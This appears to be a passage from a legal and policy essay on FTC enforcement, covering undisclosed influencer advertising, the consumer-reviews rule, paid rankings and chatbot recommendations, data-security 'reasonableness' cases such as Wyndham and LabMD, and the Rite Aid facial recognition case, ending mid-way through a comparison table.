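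The FTC has charged advertisers, a network, two influencers who owned the business they promoted, and a company that sold fake signs of popularity. It did not have to decide that only one party was responsible. In most of these cases, though, the parties had contracts with each other and knew exactly which message the money was for. The makers of a general scoring tool may know much less about how a landlord or employer uses it.

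### Whether people disclose

Researchers have found a great deal of undisclosed advertising. In *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty studied affiliate links, which earn the person who posts them a commission on each sale. They found such links in 3,472 of about 500,000 YouTube videos and 18,237 of about 2.1 million Pinterest posts. About 10% of the videos and 7% of the posts with these links had any written disclosure. The links are good evidence of a commercial connection, but the researchers relied on written descriptions and may have missed spoken disclosures.

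The European Commission reported in 2024 that consumer authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland had checked the posts of 576 influencers. Of these influencers, 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The rest may have labelled some of their adverts, so the figures do not show what share of adverts went undisclosed. The authorities also applied European law, which can impose duties on influencers that American law does not.

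In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (2023), Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler examined more than 100 million Twitter posts about 268 brands from 2014 to 2021. They estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts carried no disclosure. That share fell only slightly over the period, although regulators were enforcing the rules more strictly. The researchers could not see the contracts and inferred which posts were sponsored, so the exact figure is uncertain, but such a small decline is poor evidence that enforcement deters undisclosed advertising.

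Terry and colleagues blame the FTC's leniency. By the end of 2020, they report, the agency had sent influencers 90 educational letters and 21 follow-up letters, and had issued one ruling against individual influencers, in the CSGO Lotto case. They sum up its message as "please stop, or we might say stop again". They also cite a trade press article about fears that followers ignore labelled posts and that platforms' algorithms show these posts to fewer people. An influencer with those fears has a financial reason to leave out the label, and little to lose if the likely consequence is a letter.

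The FTC's defenders can reply that its guidance works through brands. The agency will never sue thousands of influencers, but a brand can require all its influencers to disclose and stop paying those who refuse. Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023), for example, advises companies to instruct endorsers, periodically search for their posts, and act on anything questionable. Companies had good reason to follow such advice after Microsoft avoided enforcement action in the Machinima case.

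This is plausible for large, established brands, and Ershov and colleagues found that undisclosed posts tended to come from younger brands. But a law firm's advice does not show that its clients changed their contracts or enforced them. Teami had a written policy requiring disclosure, but the FTC said the company failed to enforce it.

Consumers can also sue under other laws. According to the watchdog Truth in Advertising, plaintiffs brought a class action in February 2025 against the clothing retailer Shein and seven influencers over undisclosed adverts. They dropped their claims against four influencers, and the court entered default judgments against others.

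### Penalties for fake reviews

The FTC gained a stronger sanction in 2024, though mainly for reviews. It had already used Section 5 against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, which allegedly published only reviews of four stars or more while implying that it published them all. Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle the case, for the harm to consumers rather than as a penalty (FTC, 2022).

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) made penalties possible even for a first offence. A company that knew or should have known it was breaking the rule can owe more than $53,000 per violation. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) divides the rule into six prohibitions. Companies may not create or buy fake reviews, or make a reward depend on whether a review is positive or negative. They may not present a website they control as an independent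 source of reviews, suppress reviews while implying that the rest are representative, or buy or sell fake followers and other false signs of popularity. The rule also prohibits managers, employees and other insiders from reviewing their own company's products without disclosing the connection.

The sixth prohibition leaves a large gap, because an ordinary influencer is not an insider. If she hides that she was paid to promote a product she has actually used, the FTC generally has to rely on Section 5 and cannot fine her for a first offence. Devumi's business, by contrast, would now expose its owner to civil penalties.

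The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, but the FTC did not publicly use it for more than a year. Its first step was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In April 2026 it charged TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees posing as customers had written several thousand five-star reviews, and that bots had posted praise on social media from fake profiles. The FTC later finalised a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its owners must pay $750,000 because they could not afford the full amount.

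In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and gave them five-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that this complaint does seek civil penalties. Both cases allege plain fraud, so they show little about how the FTC would treat a company that made a debatable choice about which reviews to display.

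The Shein case of November 2026 is more useful for thinking about algorithms. The FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, while lower-rated reviews with the same words went through extra screening that delayed or blocked them (Richards, 2026, *Did you order from Shein?*). Shein allegedly presented the published reviews as an accurate picture of customers' opinions. It agreed to pay $100 million without admitting or denying the charges, though a federal judge must still approve the settlement (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). The payment also covers late deliveries and false claims about cotton, so it is impossible to say how much of it is for the reviews.

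### Paid rankings and recommendations

The Shein allegations show that the FTC can challenge an automated filter without proving that the software malfunctioned. The software may have worked exactly as Shein wanted. The alleged deception was that it did not select reviews the way shoppers would have assumed.

The same reasoning covers rankings. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a website that reviews headphones ranks a product higher because its seller has a relationship with the site, which the FTC considers misleading. The FTC brought a similar case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its information objective and unbiased but allegedly sold places in its rankings to the companies it ranked. It settled in 2020 for $350,000. In 2013, FTC staff had also written to search engine companies, asking them to make adverts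 easier to distinguish from ordinary results.

A recommendation algorithm that promotes products because sellers pay is therefore close to existing precedents, as long as people believe its results are impartial. Logan (2026) argues more broadly in *Like, Share, & Comply* that companies risk liability under Section 5 if their public statements about personalisation do not match their systems. The precedents apply less clearly when a platform promotes whatever keeps people watching, because no outside seller has paid for the recommendation and a platform that never claimed to put users' interests first may not have misled anyone.

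An impartial score can also mislead if it doesn't measure what people think it does. Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, collected ratings for its business clients as soon as customers had paid, before they had received anything. The FTC quoted its request to "rate your overall shopping experience so far". People reading the ratings would naturally have assumed they also covered the product. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, one client would have averaged 2.19 stars without these early ratings. The FTC required no payment, but its order barred Sitejabber from presenting such ratings as the views of people who had received their purchases.

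This is probably the most useful endorsement case for automated decision systems, because it concerns what a number means rather than a hidden payment. A company that sells a "tenant reliability score" would be in a similar position if the score mostly measured something other than reliability. The FTC would still need to show that the company had misled the landlords who relied on the score.

Responsibility is also less clear when a platform only carries other people's content. The reviews rule exempts websites from its ban on fake reviews when they merely host what consumers write. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its separate impersonation rule should address platforms' role in promoting scams, so the agency may come to expect more of them.

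### Chatbots and synthetic endorsers

When a chatbot recommends a product, users may not know whether a seller has paid for the answer. In 2023 Michael Atleson, the FTC attorney who compared harm from AI with data security, wrote on the agency's blog that people should know if a commercial relationship influences an AI product's response, and that companies should clearly separate paid content from the rest. This was staff advice, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a chatbot's paid recommendations. But the argument for disclosure under the Guides is straightforward where a user reasonably believes the advice is independent. A shop's own chatbot is different, because customers expect it to recommend the shop's products.

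Paid promotion is harder to label in a chatbot's answer than in an influencer's post. An influencer's contract normally specifies which post the seller is paying for. A seller could instead pay a chatbot's operator to make the model slightly more favourable to its products in every conversation, so that no particular sentence was the advert. The operator could disclose the arrangement in general terms, but users would not know whether it had changed a particular answer. A chatbot may also repeat praise from influencers who hid their payments. In that case, the operator has received nothing from the seller and has no connection of its own to disclose.

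Synthetic endorsers are easier to fit into the existing law. Since 2023 the Guides have defined an endorser as a party that is, or appears to be, a person, group or institution, so the definition covers computer-generated influencers. A company that runs such a character cannot present its adverts as somebody's independent opinion. If the character claims that a face cream cured her acne, the claim is false, because a computer-generated character cannot have acne. The TruHeight case shows that the reviews rule can now also apply to companies that use invented people.

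None of this creates a general duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The FTC can act when a company pretends that software is human in order to sell something. In 2016 the operators of the dating website Ashley Madison paid $1.6 million to settle charges by the FTC and several states, including a charge that they used fake profiles of women to lure men into paid membership. The case is harder when a company doesn't disclose its bot, because this misleads people only if they assume that they are talking to a person and would act differently if they knew otherwise. A customer who asks a chatbot for a shop's opening hours probably doesn't care whether it is human. State legislatures have written more specific duties. Since 2019 California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote, and a company can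 comply by clearly disclosing the bot.

Even a clear disclosure may not help people much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers in the laboratory had no reputation to protect, as real advisers might, but the result gives some reason to doubt that disclosing a bias offsets its effect.

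Disclosure also does not make a decision accurate or fair. A consumer who learns that a lender paid for the top place in a ranking can look further down the list. But a screening company could tell both landlord and tenant who pays it and that a machine produced the tenant's score, and the score could still be based on someone else's arrest record.

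## Data security: how "reasonable" became a legal standard

Disclosure duties do little about a company that is honest but careless. The FTC has dealt with carelessness mainly in its data security cases, where it asks whether a company took reasonable precautions with the personal information it held. The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) counts forty-seven such cases. These cases are the closest precedent for regulating automated decision systems, because in them the FTC judges how a company runs its computers as well as what it tells its customers.

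### From a broken promise to poor security

Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, ran a service that emailed people reminders to take their medicine. When Lilly closed the service in June 2001, an employee wrote a program to email the announcement, and it put all 669 subscribers' addresses in the "To" line. Each subscriber could see the others' addresses and guess what many of them were taking. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the employee had no experience with programs of this kind, and no experienced colleague reviewed or tested it before it ran.

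The FTC charged Lilly with deception. Lilly's privacy policies said that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place, and the FTC read this as a promise to take precautions "appropriate under the circumstances". In the FTC's view, Lilly broke that promise by failing to train and supervise the employee or test the program. According to the FTC's announcement, the settlement required Lilly to put someone in charge of security, identify foreseeable risks, review its precautions in writing every year, and adjust them accordingly. Most of the case was therefore about how Lilly worked, and a company that used an untested program to score job applicants could fail in much the same way. But the legal basis was still the promise, and the FTC would have needed another legal theory if Lilly had made none.

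In 2005 the FTC brought a data security case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores. The FTC alleged that BJ's stored customers' card details unencrypted for up to 30 days, in files that anyone could open with a well-known default password. BJ's also allegedly left its wireless networks poorly protected and had no adequate way of detecting intruders. Criminals made counterfeit cards with the same details and spent millions of dollars. Banks had to cancel and reissue thousands of cards, and by May 2005 BJ's faced about $13 million in outstanding claims. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case*, this was the first time the FTC had alleged a violation of Section 5 solely because a company failed to protect personal information. The FTC called the poor security itself unfair and did not accuse BJ's of deceiving anyone.

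The law professor Eric Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, wrote that apart from keeping the data too long, it was unclear what BJ's had done wrong "except get caught". He doubted that other retailers did any better. Being no worse than other retailers would have been a weak defence in an ordinary negligence case, because courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. But Goldman was right that BJ's had little warning. The FTC had acted against Nationwide Mortgage Group over its security a few months earlier, but under a separate law for financial institutions. Before June 2005, a retailer could not have found a case in which the FTC treated bad security as a violation of Section 5 when the company had made no promise about security.

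### How the FTC builds a complaint

The FTC's complaint against GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, is a good example of how the agency now argues data security cases. The FTC announced the complaint in January 2025, and GoDaddy settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC begins by showing that the company could have foreseen the danger. Its complaint, *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc*, cites a 2018 post on GoDaddy's own blog that warned website owners about outdated code, weak log-in arrangements and attacks on databases, so GoDaddy could hardly claim that it had not foreseen such attacks.

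GoDaddy did not take several ordinary precautions. In September 2020 its main inventory covered only about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it eventually identified. A year earlier, about 30,000 of its servers were running operating systems that their makers no longer patched. GoDaddy let employees administer customers' sites with only a username and password until after it discovered a break-in in March 2020. It sometimes kept system activity logs for only seven days, although its own policy required a year.

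The FTC then connects these failures to an injury. An intruder broke into GoDaddy's shared hosting system in October 2019 and stayed undetected for six months. GoDaddy found him only because it hired an outside firm to investigate after its front page went down, which someone else may have caused. By then he had the log-in details of about 28,000 customers. In 2021 someone used stolen credentials to request data on 1.2 million customers. In December 2022 GoDaddy discovered another break-in, which it believed was by the first intruder. He had used a file that GoDaddy failed to remove after the earlier attack, and he redirected some people who visited customers' websites to pornography.

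The FTC also has to show that people could not reasonably have avoided the harm. GoDaddy's customers could not inspect its security, which the company had advertised as excellent. People who visited those customers' websites had even less chance to avoid the harm, since most of them didn't know that GoDaddy was involved. Davone Jackson was in a similar position with RealPage. The FTC's theory protects people like him because it does not require a contract between the company and the person it harms.

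Finally, the FTC has to address costs and benefits. It did so here in two sentences, the second saying that GoDaddy could have fixed the problems with "well-known and low-cost technologies and techniques". It gave no figures, which a company that fought the case could have demanded.

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

This is close to the law of negligence, under which someone who fails to take reasonable care, and injures another person as a result, has to pay for the damage. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula. A person is careless if he omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*:

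*B* < *P* × *L*

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the relevant probability is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm. Suppose a shop stores 100,000 customers' card numbers, and a theft would cost each customer $80 on average, or $8 million altogether. If the chance of a theft is 5% a year, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. Encryption would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $80,000, saving customers $320,000 a year. If it costs $50,000 a year, the shop is careless not to use it. A team that watched the network day and night might then reduce the chance from 1% to 0.5%, saving another $40,000 a year. If the team costs $300,000 a year, the shop can reasonably do without it.

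The answer changes if the shop learns that the risk is higher than it thought. If thieves have just broken in and nobody knows how, the chance of another theft might be 50%. A team that halved that chance would save customers $2 million a year, so the shop should pay the $300,000.

Under its test, the FTC can act when harm is only likely, whereas a customer who sues for negligence normally has to prove that he has already suffered harm. The FTC can also add up losses that are each too small for anyone to sue over. But it usually obtains an order about future conduct rather than the compensation that a successful negligence plaintiff gets.

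The formula also looks more exact than it is, because nobody really knows the chance that criminals will steal a particular company's data next year. The FTC has mostly avoided this problem by choosing cases where the precaution was so cheap and the risk so obvious that any plausible estimates would lead to the same result.

### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's theory in a federal appeals court, and the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) sets out the facts as the FTC alleged them. Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels, each with a computer system that held guests' names, addresses and card numbers. Wyndham managed these systems, told the hotels how to configure them, and connected them to its own network in Phoenix. At one hotel the username and password for remote access were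 both "micros", after the company that developed the software.

In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's local network, guessed passwords until they got into an administrator's account at Wyndham, and sent unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts to Russia. In March 2009 hackers got in again and stole the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed only two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges. It then found the same malware the 2008 hackers had used on computers at more than thirty hotels. Late in 2009 hackers broke in a third time and stole the card details of about 69,000 people from 28 hotels. Wyndham found out in January 2010 from a credit card company. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

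The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012, alleging both unfairness and deception. The trial court denied Wyndham's request to dismiss the case, and Wyndham appealed the ruling on the unfairness claim.

Wyndham argued that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. Judge Thomas Ambro, writing for the court, found no authority for this. In negligence law a company can be liable for making a foreseeable crime easier, and Wyndham did not argue that the attacks were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon be regulating the locks on hotel doors and suing supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell should hardly be immune from liability.

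Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have passed separate laws on the security of financial, credit and children's data if the FTC already had general authority. The court answered that Congress still had reason to pass those laws, because they required the FTC to write rules and in some cases made it easier to do so.

Wyndham's most important defence was lack of fair notice. The Constitution forbids the government to punish people under a law that gives them no reasonable warning of what it prohibits. Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. Courts apply that demanding standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, because an agency may read the law more strictly than a court would and is harder to predict. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation deserved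 deference. If so, the judges had to interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant.

A company lacks fair notice of a civil law that regulates business only if the law is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The court thought the unfairness test, though "far from precise", was clear enough for companies to expect a cost-benefit analysis, which would weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security. Some cases would be borderline, but the Constitution does not guarantee companies otherwise. On the facts alleged, Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC accused it of using no firewall at all at critical points and no encryption at all for some customer files, rather than weak versions of either. After the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find against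 it.

The court found that the FTC's publications had also given Wyndham warning. A 2007 guidebook for businesses had advised against many of the practices in question. The court also showed that each of the five groups of allegations in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a company that had settled with the FTC, closely matched allegations in the Wyndham complaint. But it conceded that consent orders themselves were "of little use" for understanding what the law specifically required, because they admit no liability and deal with future conduct. It accepted that it might also be unfair to expect businesses in 2008 to have been reading FTC complaints, but did not have to decide because Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

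The ruling established that the FTC can treat poor security as unfair, but it did not decide whether Wyndham had acted unfairly. The judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham settled in December 2015 before any trial. The judges also relied partly on Wyndham's privacy policy, which told guests that the hotels followed "industry standard practices". The FTC had argued that guests could not avoid the harm because of that statement, and the court did not decide whether they could have avoided it if Wyndham had published no policy. A scoring company that has promised nothing could therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to it, although a rejected tenant could reply persuasively that they never chose the company and so could not avoid the harm.

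The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end general deference to agencies may have strengthened the fair-notice part of the ruling, though it has weakened the FTC in other respects. If courts now interpret the statute for themselves in every case, companies will find it harder to argue that they needed certainty about the FTC's own reading.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, lost before the commissioners and then won in court. According to Judge Gerald Tjoflat's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer around 2005, against company policy. The billing manager set it to share her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, that folder contained a 1,718-page file with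 the names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were using the network at any given time, and any of them could have downloaded the file.

In February 2008 Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded a LabMD file that was exposed through the file-sharing program LimeWire. It then offered LabMD its services and claimed that other people were searching for and downloading the file. An administrative law judge at the FTC later found these claims untrue and described them as Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD removed LimeWire and turned Tiversa down. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. It set up a separate entity to answer the agency's civil investigative demand, because it was in talks about a possible sale and did not want its own name on the demand.

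The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013, alleging that LabMD had no comprehensive security programme, did not train its staff adequately, and did not test its network for weaknesses. The administrative law judge dismissed the case after a hearing in 2015, because the FTC had not proved that the poor security had caused substantial injury or was likely to.

The commissioners reversed him in July 2016. They held that disclosing the file was itself an injury to privacy, even if nobody lost money, and that leaving it on LimeWire was also likely to cause substantial injury. Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC* explains that, in the commissioners' view, an practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large but improbable. This is consistent with Hand's formula, in which a large enough loss makes up for a small probability. It is harder to reconcile with the statute, which requires a practice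 to cause substantial injury or be "likely" to cause it, because people do not ordinarily call an improbable event likely.

By the time the Eleventh Circuit ruled, LabMD had gone out of business, though it still existed as a company and held its patients' data. The court left the dispute over injury unresolved. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice, and considered only whether the FTC's order was enforceable. The order required LabMD to run a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, but did not prohibit any specific practice.

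Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce such an order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD has failed to install some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC may then ask for y, and then for z, until the judge is managing the company's computers. LabMD could also face a penalty of up to $41,484 for each day of a continuing violation. The appeals court found the order unenforceable and threw it out.

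It makes sense to demand more precision from an order than from the statute, because normally only the breach of an order leads to fines. This would explain why a company can break the law by being unreasonable, as both courts at least assumed, even though the FTC cannot order it to be reasonable. The court in LabMD's case also suggested an order that would have worked, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

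Tjoflat also thought that substantial injury was not enough by itself, and that a practice had to be unfair under an established standard in a statute, the Constitution or the common law. He took the FTC's standard against LabMD to be negligence. On this reading, the FTC could use negligence to act against a carelessly built scoring system, but would have more difficulty with one that was built carefully and harmed people anyway.

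The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could choose the Eleventh.

### Orders with specific duties

Many of the FTC's existing settlements used the same general language as the LabMD order. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, wrote that the LabMD decision cast doubt on whether the agency could enforce those settlements. The FTC soon began to write more detailed ones. When it settled with LightYear, which made software for car dealers, its order required controls on access to data and an annual certificate of compliance from a senior manager. Manatt's *Tech Company Settles Data Security Action With FTC* quotes Joe Simons, the FTC's chair at the time, saying the order contained "additional and significant improvements".

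In the Drizly case, the FTC extended responsibility beyond the company to its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Drizly ran an online marketplace for alcohol. In 2018 an employee posted the log-in details for the company's cloud computing account on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, and hackers used Drizly's servers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the FTC, Drizly and Rellas knew about the problem but did not fix the company's security. In 2020 a hacker got in through an employee's account, found more log-in details on GitHub, and stole information about 2.5 million people.

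The order, which the commissioners made final in January 2023, requires Drizly to destroy personal data it doesn't need and to publish its reasons for collecting the rest. It also applies to Rellas personally. If he becomes chief executive, majority owner or a senior officer responsible for security at another business that collects information from more than 25,000 people, he has to set up a security programme there too. *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order Holding Drizly, LLC and Its CEO Accountable* (Chakravarty and Zambrano, 2023) reports that this duty lasts ten years. Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against the company but dissented from including Rellas.

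The FTC's order in *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* is the clearest answer to LabMD. It still contains a general duty to run a security programme, but an outsider could check many of its other requirements. Within 90 days GoDaddy had to keep a central inventory of its hardware and software, with an alert for every item that was out of date. Within 180 days it had to disconnect equipment that no longer received security fixes or, if that was not feasible, protect it and write a plan for disconnecting it. Employees must log in with more than a password, and a code sent by text message does not count. GoDaddy must scan its networks for weaknesses every day and test them with a simulated attack every year. An independent assessor must review the programme every two years for twenty years, though assessors have missed serious problems at other companies.

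A judge can find out whether GoDaddy scanned its network on a given day without deciding what "reasonable" means. But a list of specific requirements goes out of date. The FTC partly addressed this by letting GoDaddy substitute other log-in methods if they are widely adopted and at least as secure, and if the employee in charge of security explains the choice in writing.

The FTC also changed the wording of its complaints. It had accused BJ's, Wyndham and LabMD of practices that were unreasonable "taken together", but it accused GoDaddy of practices that failed to provide reasonable security "taken individually or together". The change was probably a response to the Eleventh Circuit's criticism that the FTC had not identified a specific unfair act.

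Support for these cases has continued through changes of administration. The commissioners approved the Drizly settlement 4-0 under Lina Khan and finalized the GoDaddy settlement 3-0 under Andrew Ferguson. Melissa Holyoak dissented only from the count about GoDaddy's claim to comply with rules on European data, the FTC reported.

In December 2025 the agency settled with Illusory Systems, which runs Nomad, a service for moving digital assets. Tilley reports in *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company to Return Millions Stolen by Hackers* that hackers stole about $186 million from its customers in 2022. Illusory agreed to return whatever it had recovered and not yet paid back. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, restated the old standard: "The FTC Act requires companies to take reasonable security measures."

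The order against Illuminate Education became final on 5 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* (2026). Illuminate held data about schoolchildren and stored some of it unencrypted until January 2022, although a contractor had warned it of many weaknesses as early as 2020. It must now limit access to the data, review that access regularly, and keep an inventory of what it holds. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education* notes that this order and the one against Illusory run for ten years, half the usual term.

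### Whether companies can know the standard in advance

Critics of this approach object that a company learns what security was reasonable only after it has been breached. The FTC normally acts after a breach and lists everything it finds wrong. Other companies reading the list cannot tell which failures mattered most, or whether any of them would have been unlawful alone. They also see only the companies that hackers got into. Companies that were not breached may have had the same weaknesses, and the FTC rarely publishes an account of security that was good enough.

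The FTC's defenders can point out that the lists of security failures are repetitive. Default passwords, missing encryption and a failure to watch for intruders appear in the case against BJ's and again in the one against Wyndham. In Drizly's case, the FTC noted that its 2018 complaint against Uber had already described a breach that began with poor security on GitHub. Companies can also learn from standards that the FTC did not write. BJ's had broken the banks' security rules by keeping card data too long. Several companies also had more direct warnings: Drizly from its own 2018 incident, Illuminate from its contractor, and Wyndham from its first breach.

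So the objection was good in 2005 but has become much weaker, at least for basic precautions. It still applies to a company that has taken those precautions and is deciding whether to pay for something expensive, like the monitoring team in the example. FTC complaints give that company little guidance, because the agency has mostly sued companies that neglected much cheaper measures.

### Whether automated decisions meet the same conditions

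The reasonableness standard worked as well as it did partly because of features of data security that the FTC did not create. Engineers largely agree on the basic precautions, breaches tend to be discovered, and much of the damage is financial and can be measured.

Automated decision-making has fewer shared technical norms than data security. Most engineers would agree that a company should test a system before using it, keep records of what it does, and check its results against what happened. They do not agree on how many errors are too many. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

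Regulating algorithms also involves a trade-off that data security mostly lacks. Encrypting card numbers costs money but doesn't expose any other customer to fraud. If a tenant-screening company makes its software more lenient, it will reject fewer good tenants but approve more people who don't pay their rent. The FTC would have to say which mix of errors is reasonable, and it has no body of engineering practice to rely on.

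Bad decisions by algorithms are harder to detect than data breaches. Stolen card numbers lead to fraudulent charges, which customers and banks notice, and every state requires companies to tell people about many kinds of breach. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program may assume that someone else was better qualified. Tenants are somewhat better protected, because federal credit reporting law requires a landlord who rejects someone over a screening report to tell them so and name the company that supplied it. But a rejected tenant cannot tell whether the software's mistake was rare or common. Only someone with the company's records can see the pattern, so the FTC would probably have to investigate to get the kind of evidence that a breach makes public.

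Some of the losses can be measured in money, such as Davone Jackson's motel bills, and losing a home is a more tangible injury than having one's name in a file that perhaps only Tiversa downloaded. It is harder to prove that the faulty report caused these losses. The FTC might have to show that the landlord would have accepted Jackson if the report had been correct, while a bank can identify a fraudulent charge from its own records.

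The precedent therefore fits best where a company skipped an inexpensive, familiar check that would have reduced errors of every kind. Comparing dates of birth before attaching an arrest record to a rental applicant is one such check, because it protects innocent applicants without helping anyone hide a real record. The FTC used similar reasoning in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its facial recognition system. An order to compare dates of birth would also be specific enough to satisfy the Eleventh Circuit, while an order to make the software "reasonably accurate" probably would not.

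## Automated decision systems: the cases so far

The FTC appears to have applied the reasonableness standard from its data security cases to an automated decision system only once. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of an unfair practice because facial recognition software in its shops repeatedly misidentified customers as thieves. The FTC has more often sued companies for exaggerating what such systems can do, and it enforces an older statute on the accuracy of credit and background reports.

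### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. The FTC's (2023) complaint, filed in a federal court in Pennsylvania, describes how the system worked. Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences, or that police had asked shops to look out for. Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and an outside vendor's software compared each new picture with those in the database, scoring how likely each pair was to show the same person.

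If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, shop employees received an alert on their phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. The usual instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

Many of the pictures in the database were of poor quality. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they used blurry stills from security cameras, snapshots from their phones and photographs of video screens. One vendor had warned that without good photographs "an enrollment is not useful". Staff regularly ignored Rite Aid's own rules about lighting, angle and facial expression. One picture, which carried an instruction to contact the police, caused "dozens of false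 alerts" on the day it was uploaded.

Rite Aid never measured how often the alerts were wrong. It did not ask either of its two vendors for test results, although the first vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract. It tried the system in a few shops before expanding it, but did not work out the rate of false alerts there either. An internal presentation in favour of the expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The second vendor's software let employees mark an alert as a bad match, and Rite Aid's policy required them to record what happened after every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees did not record this for about two-thirds of alerts.

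Even so, employees recorded thousands of bad matches in those months, and the locations of the alerts suggest there were many more. Over 5,000 alerts came from shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. A picture that a shop in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

Employees acted on many of these alerts. They followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families, or told them to leave without the medicine they had come for. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so upset. They called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

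The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially likely to suffer from these errors. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with facial recognition were in such areas. Alerts with low scores were more often wrong, and alerts were more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person in the database had a typically female name. This evidence is indirect because nobody had measured each group's error rate, but Rite Aid could have produced better evidence by testing the system.

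Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition.

### Comparison with a data security complaint

The FTC built this complaint much like its data security complaints. The table compares it with the complaint against GoDaddy, the website host.

| | GoDaddy (data security) | Rite Aid (facial recognition) |
|---|---|---|
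| Warning | Its own blog described similar dangers to websites | A vendor told it that picture quality was "extremely important" |
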